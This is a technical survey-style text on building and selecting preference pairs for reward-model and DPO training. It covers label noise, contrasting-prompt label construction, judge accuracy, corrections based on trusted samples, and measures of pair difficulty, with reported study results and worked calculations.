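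The harmlessness labels don't fit the model. Random errors can pull a judge's accuracy down to 50% but not below it, so the judge must have had a systematic preference that the separate reward model didn't share. Training made this worse. The reward model trained on the 7B judge's labels agreed with only 35.6% of 2,000 human choices about harmlessness, while the one trained on constructed labels agreed with 52.4%. Yang and colleagues warn that the people had somewhat different instructions from the judge, so the figures may understate how well both methods work.

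Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the pairs fixed and changing only the labels. They had LLaMA judge and relabel the contrasting pairs, trained a policy on each set of labels, and asked GPT-4 which policy's responses were better.

| Task | Constructed labels preferred, 7B | Constructed labels preferred, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
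| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the constructed labels worked much better than the judge's. LLaMA-7B could write a good and a bad response on request but couldn't reliably tell them apart afterwards. At 30B, the results for harmlessness and helpfulness were close, and the judge's labels were clearly better for story outlines. The contrast between prompts also mattered at 7B. GPT-4 compared the policy trained on contrasting prompts with one trained on pairs where both responses came from the positive prompt and the judge chose between them. It preferred the first in 81% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the task.

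Geng and colleagues found that labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's choices 80.5% of the time. If GPT-4o's choices were the truth, $m$ would be about 1.2. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels was no better on average than the one trained on size-based labels, but it scored higher on a test of truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7). Geng and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, so agreement with a model of this kind can differ considerably from agreement with people.

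An imperfect stand-in can make labels look better or worse than they are. Suppose the stand-in is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes. A measured agreement of 68% would then mean that 86% of the labels were right. But if the stand-in and the guided generator share a bias, for example toward confident prose, their agreement overstates the labels' accuracy. Developers can measure agreement on a small sample before generating a full dataset. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of about 74% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

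### Why labels that are right only on average can still teach

Suppose that one response in each pair is clearly better, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, picked at random, is wrong. Write $x$ for the better response's score minus the other's. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(x) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-x)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(x) = 1 - \varepsilon$. If 20% of labels are wrong, the reward model learns a difference of 1.4 in favour of the better response. With perfect labels the difference would keep growing, but the order is the same in both cases. The order disappears only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and reverses above it.

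Wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, the useful signal is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, while the random variation between pairs stays about the same. A reward model therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to learn a subtle difference as well as it would from correct labels. It needs 2.7 times as many when 80.5% of labels are right, 7.7 times when 68% are, and more than 150 times when 54% are. Constructed pairs are easy enough to produce that needing 2.7 times as many hardly matters, and perhaps needing 7.7 times as many doesn't either.

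If the developer knows $\varepsilon$, a corrected loss can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss. The guide puts most human annotation at an $\varepsilon$ of between 0.05 and 0.2. The correction restores the size of the score differences but adds no information, so the developer still needs the extra pairs.

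All of this assumes that the errors are random. If a helpful prompt improves advice but makes the model over-explain simple facts, and a fifth of the questions are factual, about 80% of the labels might still be right. But the reward model would learn the wrong order for factual questions, and more data would only reinforce the mistake. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' proof about two weak teachers no longer holds if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own too strongly.

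Label accuracy also gives no warning when guidance changes something besides quality. The two-distribution model shows this if each response has another feature, such as length, which varies independently of quality with a standard deviation of 1. If guidance raises quality by $m$ and length by $k$, the reward model that best fits the labels gives each response a score of

$$m \times \text{quality} + k \times \text{length}$$

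With $m = 1$ and $k = 2$, length counts for twice as much as quality. Yet 76% of the labels are right, the same share as if the lengths had been equal. This is a good reason to follow Yang and colleagues' advice to keep the two prompts as similar as possible, even if this reduces the contrast somewhat.

### Judges, and a model's own probabilities

When the conditions fail, the obvious alternative is to have a model judge the pairs. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs that users of a public chatbot arena had already voted on. It agreed with 68.1% of the votes. Not all the disagreements are the judge's mistakes, because each vote records one person's taste and some users vote carelessly. Still, a small reward model trained on 110,000 of the judge's labels predicted held-out preferences worse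 than one trained on 45,000 human labels.

A judge's accuracy depends as much on the pairs as on the judge. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* reports that GPT-4, a much older model than Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with people on 87.4% of 1,000 pairs, each containing a safer and a less safe response. Agreement was 56.8% for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 60.6% for the one with 13 billion and 66.2% for the one with 70 billion.

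The same study, whose method is called DLMA, gets much better labels from the small models without asking them for a verdict. It generates the two responses with contrasting prompts, as in RLCD, then calculates how probable each response is under each prompt. For responses $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$R = \log\frac{p(a \mid +)}{p(a \mid -)} - \log\frac{p(b \mid +)}{p(b \mid -)}$$

where $+$ and $-$ stand for the positive and negative prompts. DLMA treats $a$ as better if $R$ is above zero. These labels agreed with people on 79.4% of pairs for the 7B model, compared with 56.8% when the same model acted as a judge.

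By Bayes' rule, $R$ is the logarithm of the odds that $a$ came from the positive prompt and $b$ from the negative one, given that one response came from each. The developer already knows which prompt produced which response, so the score is useful for identifying pairs in which the prompts had little effect, or the opposite of their usual effect. In the two-distribution model, $R$ would equal $m$ times the difference in quality. With real text, $R$ also reflects every other difference the prompts cause, and because it adds up contributions from each word, long responses can get extreme scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

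The score did track quality on one safety dataset. GPT-4 preferred the positively prompted response in 35% of pairs with a score between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with a score above 30. GPT-4 could call a tie, so the 35% doesn't mean most labels in that range were wrong. DPO also produced a better policy when it used the score as a margin by which the chosen response's implicit reward should exceed the rejected one's. That policy won 30% of comparisons with a policy trained without the score, lost 17% and tied the rest.

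DLMA can check pairs that a developer has constructed, but it can't replace a general judge. On responses from an existing dataset, the 7B model's labels agreed with people only 51.0% of the time. If neither prompt would have produced a response, the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts carries little information about its quality.

### Known answers

In maths and similar subjects, a developer can label responses by checking them. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) had two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, answer each question several times, and used a program to compare their answers with the known one. When a question got both right and wrong answers, a correct response was paired with an incorrect one. The training set of about 420,000 pairs included 180,000 synthetic pairs from question sets with known answers. Most of these 180,000 needed neither a judge nor a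 rule about which generator was better.

This procedure also selects questions by difficulty. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, eight attempts will almost always include both a right and a wrong answer. If it answers correctly 99% of the time, eight attempts will include both only about 8% of the time. The pairs therefore come mostly from questions that are neither trivial nor impossible for the generating model.

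Such labels are very accurate about the final answer but measure nothing else. A response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or explain the problem well and slip in the last line. In Yu and colleagues' visual question-answering tests, choosing pairs by the final answer alone made the policy worse, while using detailed checklists improved it. Checking answers is most useful when the developer wants to teach correctness.

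### Keeping pairs on which two signals agree

A developer who has two imperfect labels for each pair can keep only the pairs whose labels agree. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does this for records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Three judge models score each record from 1 to 5, and the median scores determine the order within each pair. The developers deliberately include pairs that differ by one point as well as pairs that differ by two or more. A judge model then compares the two records directly, and the developers keep the pair only if this comparison gives the same order. None of the judge models produced the records they judge.

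If two labels are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and their errors are independent, the pairs on which they agree are correctly labelled with probability

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

Two labels that are 74% and 68% accurate would agree on 59% of pairs, and 86% of those pairs would be labelled correctly. By the rule that a pair's value is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the pairs on which the labels agree would be worth about 30% more than the full set labelled with the more accurate of the two.

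Real errors are rarely independent, because both labels are wrong more often on close pairs. If agreement raised accuracy only to 80%, the filtered set would be worth about 8% less than the full one. Filtering by agreement also removes close pairs more often than distant ones, since two noisy labels agree on a close pair only about half the time. The calculation ignores this change in difficulty, which could be the larger effect.

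The evidence is divided on a related filter, which drops labels in which the labelling model has low confidence. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one sixteenth of a labelled dataset. They then had the model label the rest, kept only the labels with at least 80% confidence, retrained the model, and repeated the process. After three rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 68.8% to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% they got with all the human labels.

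*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), by contrast, kept every pair. Its labels come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Dropping the pairs with uncertain labels made the remaining labels only marginally more accurate, which did not justify the smaller dataset. The probe's confidence poorly predicted whether its labels were correct, and its most confident errors had no obvious pattern.

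The two studies also use the labels differently. He and colleagues train a model on its own predictions, and they argue that keeping all of the predictions would leave the model unchanged. A developer who uses one model to label pairs for training another has less reason to filter them, unless the labeller's confidence predicts its accuracy. Comparing confidence with accuracy on a few hundred trusted pairs would show whether it does.

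### Correcting labels with a small trusted sample

Filtering can't remove a bias that the labeller is confident about, but a small set of reliable labels can reveal one. This requires some human labelling, though far less than labelling every pair. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that simply mixing a few human-labelled pairs with many judge-labelled ones generally doesn't remove the judge's bias. Consistent with this, Driss and colleagues found that adding 45,000 human labels to 110,000 judge labels gave a better reward model than the judge labels alone, but not a better one than the human labels alone.

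Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, give the simplest form of a correction, which they apply to image generators:

1. Have the judge label every pair, including the trusted ones, and calculate the average DPO loss with these labels.
2. On the trusted pairs alone, calculate the average loss with the human labels and subtract the average loss with the judge's labels.
3. Add the result of step 2 to the loss from step 1, and train on the sum.

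Step 2 estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the loss. If the trusted pairs are a random sample, the corrected loss is right on average, however bad the judge is. The correction is zero when the judge is perfect, and every pair then counts fully. If the judge is useless, training in effect relies on the human labels.

The correction is right on average, but Pham and colleagues show that it is equivalent to exaggerating the human labels wherever the judge disagrees with them. With 1,000 trusted pairs among 10,000, each disagreement counts ten times, so a few careless human labels could do real damage. Xia and colleagues use the same correction for language models and add weights for when the trusted responses came from a different generator. The weights are ratios of the probabilities that the two generators assign to whole responses. These ratios can vary enormously for long texts,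 so it is safer to draw the trusted sample from the pairs that need correcting.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback on single responses, such as likes, and estimates two error rates separately for each example. A good response is marked as bad with probability $\mu$, and a bad one is marked as good with probability $\nu$. A small network predicts both rates from the text, and is trained to make the corrected feedback match the trusted labels of similar responses. The reward model's loss then divides by $1 - \mu - \nu$, which plays the same part as $1 - 2\varepsilon$ in the DPO correction, so the two rates must add up to less than 1.

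Separate rates make sense for preference pairs too, since a label is far more likely to be wrong when the gap is small. But the correction gives the least reliable labels a lot of weight. If a label has a 45% chance of being wrong, the DPO correction multiplies its ordinary loss by 5.5 and subtracts 4.5 times the loss with the label reversed. When errors depend only on the gap, as in the two-distribution model, the Bradley-Terry loss already accounts for them. The correction is more useful for errors with other causes, such as a judge's bias toward a particular style.

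Driss and colleagues weight each training pair instead of estimating error rates. They calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the trained reward model, then adjust the weights to improve its predictions on a trusted set. With these weights, training on judge-labelled pairs alone came close to training on human-labelled ones, and combining the two beat human labels alone. The trusted sets contained between 3,000 and about 6,800 pairs, which a developer could also have used as ordinary training data. In a test on science, maths and coding questions with a fixed number of trusted pairs, reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest worked best.

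## Measuring how hard a pair is, and why the middle should teach most

A pair is harder when its two responses are closer in quality, but nobody can observe the true gap. Developers estimate difficulty in several ways, and a pair that looks easy by one measure can look hard by another. The choice of measure matters because the case for intermediate pairs depends on both how far apart the responses really are and how well the model in training can already tell them apart.

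### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | A reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one | A reward model |
| Rating gap | A judge's rating of the chosen response minus its rating of the rejected one | A capable judge model |
| Implicit reward gap | $s(y_c) - s(y_r)$, from the DPO formula | A model after preference training, and a copy from before it |
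| Held-out loss | The DPO loss on the pair, under models that trained on other pairs | Several extra training runs |
| Prompt difficulty | The average score of several sampled responses to the prompt | The policy and a reward model |

The score gap takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on which policy the developer plans to train. Its units differ between reward models, so a gap of 2 may be wide for one and narrow for another. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the accuracy of preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters roughly matches the Bradley-Terry prediction from the score gap. If another reward model's accuracy doesn't match, a developer can use some trusted pairs to rescale its scores.

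Ratings are easier to interpret but coarser. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses them to sort UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10, and repeated the work with a reward model's scores in case GPT-4 was biased.

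Because implicit rewards all start at zero, the gap between them can't rank pairs before training. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, calculate the gap with a different model that has already been trained on preferences. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use the policy itself with SimPO's implicit reward, which is the average log probability per token multiplied by a constant. This reward is nonzero before training, but it mostly reflects which response the policy would more naturally write.

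A large implicit gap can also be meaningless. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained translation models with DPO on clear preferences only, then tested them on pairs of equally good translations. The models usually gave one translation a nearly 100% probability of being better, so these ties would have counted as very easy pairs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives examples where the implicit gap is a poor guide to a pair's quality, taken from a dataset of human comparisons.

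Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by its held-out loss. They split the dataset in half at random, train one model on each half, and calculate each model's loss on the half it didn't see. They do this three times, which takes six training runs, and average the three losses for each pair. The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of an implicit reward gap, so it differs from the previous measure mainly in which model supplies the gap.

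They use the held-out loss as an easier-to-compute substitute for the *learned step*, the point in training after which the implicit reward gap on an unseen pair stays above 0.4. Across four models and ten training runs each, 300 test pairs passed this point in much the same order. The average learned step and the average held-out loss correlated at 0.92 or higher for every model. Difficulty measured this way is therefore repeatable, but the test doesn't show what causes it, since models would also consistently learn a mislabeled pair late.

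### The difficulty of the prompt

The measures of prompt difficulty don't use the pair. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* samples ten responses to each prompt and calls the prompt difficult if their average score is low. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, it put more than 85% of them in the same quarter as this measure did. The difficulty rankings for two policies had a correlation of about 0.68, so a prompt that is difficult for one policy is often, but not always, difficult for another.

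Li and colleagues instead measure how much the responses to a prompt vary in perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a language model predicts the text. This variation had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of prompt complexity, but its correlation with the rating gap was only 0.12 on one dataset and 0.08 on another. Knowing that a prompt is complex therefore barely helps predict whether two answers to it are close in rating.

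In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) look for prompts whose responses differ in quality. They sample several responses to each prompt, use an outside reward model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others, and calculate the variance of these probabilities. The variance is near zero for "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same answer every time. It is high for "How to hack a computer?", which may get either a refusal or instructions. A prompt that the policy always answers equally badly counts as difficult because its average score is low, but as uninformative because its variance is low.

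Guo and colleagues also prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance, if the probabilities come from the policy's own implicit rewards. Taken literally, this means DPO could never start, because the implicit rewards are all zero at the beginning of training, which makes the variance zero too. Their version for an outside reward model avoids this contradiction by adding error terms, but these can be large enough to make the limit uninformative.

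### One pair, five readings

Suppose a user asks whether a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% is back where it started. The chosen response is "No. £100 falls to £80, then rises to £96." The rejected response takes three friendly, well-organised paragraphs to explain that the two changes cancel out. The readings below are invented but plausible.

| Measure | Reading | Verdict | Possible reason |
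|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3 | Hard | The reward model gives high scores to long, polished answers |
| Rating gap | 9 − 2 = 7 | Easy | The judge catches the wrong answer |
| Implicit reward gap | 0.6 − (−0.9) = 1.5 | Easy | The model that supplies it has trained on many maths pairs |
| Held-out loss | 1.3 | Hard | In most other pairs in the dataset, the chosen response is longer |
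| Prompt difficulty | Average score in the top quarter | Easy | The policy nearly always answers this question well |

A held-out loss of 1.3 means the models give the labelled order a probability of only 27%. A developer who discarded pairs with a high held-out loss would lose this one, whereas discarding pairs with a small rating gap would keep it. The pair is worth keeping because its label is right and it would correct a bad habit.

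Score gaps and rating gaps estimate the true gap. Implicit reward gaps and held-out losses measure how well a particular model orders the pair.

### How much information a comparison carries

Suppose that quality is a single number and that the better of two responses wins a comparison with probability $p = \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the gap. A reward model has to learn how strongly preferences depend on quality. Let it multiply quality by an unknown factor $\theta$, whose true value is 1. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$ is $d(1-p)$ if the better response wins and $-dp$ if it loses. The average square of this slope is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation helps to pin down an unknown quantity:

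$$p \cdot d^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p) \cdot d^2p^2 = d^2\,p(1-p)$$

The table illustrates this formula with calculated values, not measured ones. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate $\theta$ with a standard error of 0.1.

| Gap $d$ | Better response wins | Information | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 | 40,000 |
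| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,100 |

Comparing two nearly equal responses reveals little about $\theta$, because they split the wins almost evenly whatever $\theta$ is. A very wide gap also reveals little, because the better response wins almost every time for a large range of $\theta$. The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 gives at least half the maximum. The shape doesn't depend much on the logistic curve. With normally distributed errors, as in the Thurstone model, the peak comes where the better response wins 94% of the time.

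Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same idea to real reward models. The last layer of a reward model computes its score from a list of features. If $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the pair contributes

$$v v^{\top} p(1-p)$$

to the Fisher information matrix, which is the version of the formula for many unknown weights. They recommend comparisons with "moderate reward differences", and point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

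Their selection method picks the batch of pairs whose combined matrix has the largest determinant, which favours varied features and uncertain results. They tested it on responses from three language models, using public reward models instead of human annotators. The method produced better and more stable reward models than picking pairs closest to 50%, picking pairs with the largest predicted gap, or maximising the variety of features alone. This fits the argument that pairs of intermediate difficulty should teach most, but it isn't a direct test, because the methods differed in more than the size of the gap.

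*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains that the best set of comparisons depends on the values the comparisons are meant to estimate. To choose comparisons, Shen and colleagues use the current reward model's estimates and update them after each round of labelling.

The theory for DPO gives less support to a peak at intermediate difficulty. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove upper and lower limits on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. Both limits depend on a matrix built from squared differences without the factor $p(1-p)$, so by this criterion a pair is always more informative when its responses differ more. The factor drops out because they assume bounded scores, which keeps $p(1-p)$ away from zero. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary samples from one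 policy, but it excludes the very easy pairs for which the information would fall.

### The average push from an unreliable label

The information formula assumes that labels follow the true preferences, and it ignores what the model has already learned. Both matter in practice. Let $q$ be the probability that a pair's label is right, and let $p$ now stand for the probability that the model in training gives to the true order. A correct label pushes the model's score difference up in proportion to $1-p$, and a wrong label pushes it down in proportion to $p$. The average push is

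$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

A pair therefore teaches the right order only to the extent that its label is more reliable than the model. For example, constructed labels have accuracy $q = \sigma(3d)$ when guidance raises quality by three standard deviations, and a model that has learned part of the difference might have $p = \sigma(d)$.

| Gap $d$ | Label is right, $q$ | Model's probability, $p$ | Average push, $q - p$ |
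|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 52% | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 57% | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 69% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The pairs at 0.1 and 3 give the same average push for opposite reasons. The label at 0.1 is hardly better than a coin toss, while the one at 3 is almost certainly right, but the model already ranks that pair correctly.

Very easy pairs mainly waste computation, while very hard ones also add noise. At a gap of 0.1, individual pushes are about +0.48 or −0.52 and nearly cancel, so their standard deviation is ten times their average. At a gap of 3, nearly every push is +0.05. The added noise is a reason to choose a gap slightly too wide rather than slightly too narrow.

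The exact position of the peak is not very reliable. If the model can adjust only the factor $\theta$, the same push changes $\theta$ more for a wider pair, and the best gap in this example moves from 0.8 to about 1.5.

Huang and colleagues propose a measure close to $q - p$, but in units of reward. They subtract the policy's current implicit reward gap from a target, which is the score gap from a reward model. The larger the result, the more the policy still has to learn from the pair. They also prove that, in an idealised setting where the target is exactly right, always training on the pair with the largest discrepancy takes less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random.

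A reward model's target is sometimes wrong, and its errors do the most damage when its preference differs most from the policy's. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. The difference between these margins is 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average, so the pair would be among the first chosen for training. If the two margins are converted into probabilities, $q$ appears to be 0.998 and $p$ is 0.004, so training would push the policy toward the wrong answer almost as strongly as possible.

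They therefore compare only the sizes of the two gaps and ignore their signs. The pair then scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on pairs chosen this way than on pairs chosen by plain subtraction. However, a pair doesn't score higher when the policy is confidently wrong about it, even though the policy has a lot to learn from it. The measure also needs a constant to put the two kinds of reward on the same scale, which they leave to tuning.

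### Theories that favour one extreme

Qi and colleagues conclude that the closest pairs teach the model most. They reason that if the model never orders a pair wrongly, the factor $1-p$ in the DPO gradient is largest when the implicit gap is zero. This is the $q - p$ argument with $q$ fixed at 1. They acknowledge that negative gaps are undesirable because they mean the model disagrees with the label. But their method selects pairs with the lowest signed gap first, so it starts with these disagreements. Some of these pairs will usefully correct the model, but others will be mislabeled.

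*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that DPO converges faster on pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the policy. By the $q - p$ argument, the policy has little left to learn from such pairs. The theory compares upper limits on the remaining error, and a smaller upper limit for one selection rule doesn't establish that the policy learns faster under that rule.

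A close pair may not be very useful even if it is labelled perfectly. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which the model assigns the better solution a 50% chance in a pair with a large reward gap, and only 8% in a pair with a negligible one. The logistic loss weights the gradient by 0.5 for the important pair and 0.92 for the trivial one. The paper therefore weights each pair by its reward gap. For responses to a user, too, mistaking a terrible answer for a good one is worse than confusing two good answers, and neither the information formula nor $q - p$ accounts for this.

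### What moves the best gap

The $q - p$ formula makes it possible to change the labels and the model separately. These figures are again calculated illustrations.

| Label is right with probability | Model's probability for the true order | Best gap | Average push there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(3d)$ | 50% on every pair | As wide as possible | Almost 0.50 |
| $\sigma(3d)$ | $\sigma(0.3d)$ | 1.2 | 0.38 |
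| $\sigma(3d)$ | $\sigma(d)$ | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| $\sigma(3d)$ | $\sigma(2d)$ | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| $\sigma(2d)$ | $\sigma(d)$ | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| $\sigma(10d)$ | $\sigma(d)$ | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 100% | $\sigma(d)$ | As narrow as possible | Almost 0.50 |

Better labels move the best gap towards harder pairs, and with perfect labels the middle has no advantage. Similarly, if labels follow $\sigma(ad)$, the information about $a$ peaks at $d = 2.4/a$, which is 2.4 when $a = 1$ and 0.8 when $a = 3$. Closer pairs should therefore become useful when a developer replaces a weak judge with a strong one.

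A model that has learned more also benefits from harder pairs, as long as the labels remain more reliable than the model. At the start of DPO, every pair has a probability of 50%, so the widest gaps give the largest push. As training goes on, the push shrinks and so does the best gap, which fits the small gain that Xu and colleagues got from asking for better rejected responses in each round. Once the model orders pairs more accurately than the labels do, $q - p$ is negative at every gap, and further training lowers the probability the model gives to orders it had right.

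Larger models seem to handle hard pairs better, although size isn't the same as how much a model has learned. Gao and colleagues ranked a small, carefully filtered dataset from easy to hard and found that the best share to train on rose from the easiest 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to the easiest 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Both figures are approximate because they are peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, two weaker policies gained less from difficult prompts than from easy ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about the same from both.

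If the best pair depends on the model, no fixed difficulty score can identify it for every model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by estimating each pair's influence, which is how much a training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. For DPO, influence is proportional to $1-p$ multiplied by how closely the direction in which the pair moves the model matches the average direction for the validation pairs. It therefore measures both how much the model has left to learn from a pair and whether learning it would help elsewhere.

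One study found that a pair can help one model and harm another, and that pairs of medium influence trained two small models best. Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. A substitute that combines the implicit reward gap with the difference between two models' losses took five minutes.

### More than one quality

The calculations so far put quality on a single scale. Suppose instead that one response is warmer by 2 units, the other is more accurate by 2, and readers value the two qualities equally. The score gap is zero, so the pair looks as hard as possible, but by Shen and colleagues' formula it carries $2^2 \times 0.25 = 1$ unit of information about how much warmth matters, more than twice the maximum on a single scale. A judge's or reader's choice in such pairs helps to show how people weigh warmth against accuracy, whereas a constructed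 label records only which response had help.

The calculations also rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one fixed value. If half of readers strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, their labels will split evenly, just as they would for a close pair. More labels would confirm the split but wouldn't make the pair more useful for a policy that has to give everyone the same answer.

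Both arguments also assume that the model can reduce its loss only by learning about quality. Learning a shortcut such as formatting widens the implicit reward gap and lowers the held-out loss, just as learning to recognise the better answer does.

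## Whether to keep, drop or reorder the hard pairs

A developer can change the difficulty of an existing set of pairs without generating new ones, by training on only some of the pairs or by changing their order. Studies of this from 2025 and 2026, mostly on UltraFeedback, reached opposite conclusions. Most of the evidence comes from policies trained with DPO. Win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2 unless stated otherwise.

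### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out loss and train on the easiest, a method they call Selective DPO. On UltraFeedback they kept half the pairs.

| Policy | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, easiest half | Length-adjusted, all pairs | Length-adjusted, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

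The raw win rate rose by 10 to 16 points. The length-adjusted gains are smaller, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so different training settings may explain some of the gain. In their own runs on four models with the same settings throughout, including the hard pairs still lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

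Dropping hard pairs lowered maths scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain that the discarded pairs included many maths questions, and that the policy often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. The other three policies scored 1 to 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

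### Small gaps and negative gaps

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, give a theoretical reason to drop pairs with small gaps. They suppose that random noise is added to the true score difference before the label is drawn. On average, the noise pulls the probability of the correct label towards 50%, so the model that best fits the labels has smaller weights than the true one, which they call parameter shrinkage. For example, if the true difference is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the correct order gets about 77% of the labels instead of 88%, and the model learns a difference of about 1.2. Selecting pairs with large estimated gaps counteracts this shrinkage, because those pairs are less likely to have the wrong label.

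Some labels are wrong, which is a stronger argument for dropping data than shrinkage alone. Shrinkage is a weak argument because, when it is uniform, it leaves the order of the responses unchanged, as with randomly flipped labels, and a DPO developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$.

Their selection method, BeeS, combines two estimates of the gap, one from a public reward model and the other from the implicit rewards of a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS converts each gap into a rough probability that the label is right, then combines the two probabilities as if their errors were independent. If either probability is zero, the result is zero, so a pair can't be selected based on one estimate alone.

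To compare selection rules, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on separate sets of 2,000 pairs and had GPT-4 judge the results. For UltraFeedback they used the original AlpacaEval, whose reference answers are easier to beat.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Score gap most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
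| Score gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Score gap most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit gap most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit gap most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with gaps near zero were somewhat worse than random ones, but pairs with negative gaps, where the scoring model disagrees with the label, were far worse. Both kinds rank as hard by held-out loss, and the negative-gap pairs rank as hardest. Much of the benefit of Selective DPO may therefore come from removing mislabeled pairs.

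Choosing the pairs with the widest gaps didn't always work well either. On the summaries, training on the pairs with the most positive implicit gaps did worse than training on random pairs, while BeeS did much better than either estimate by itself.

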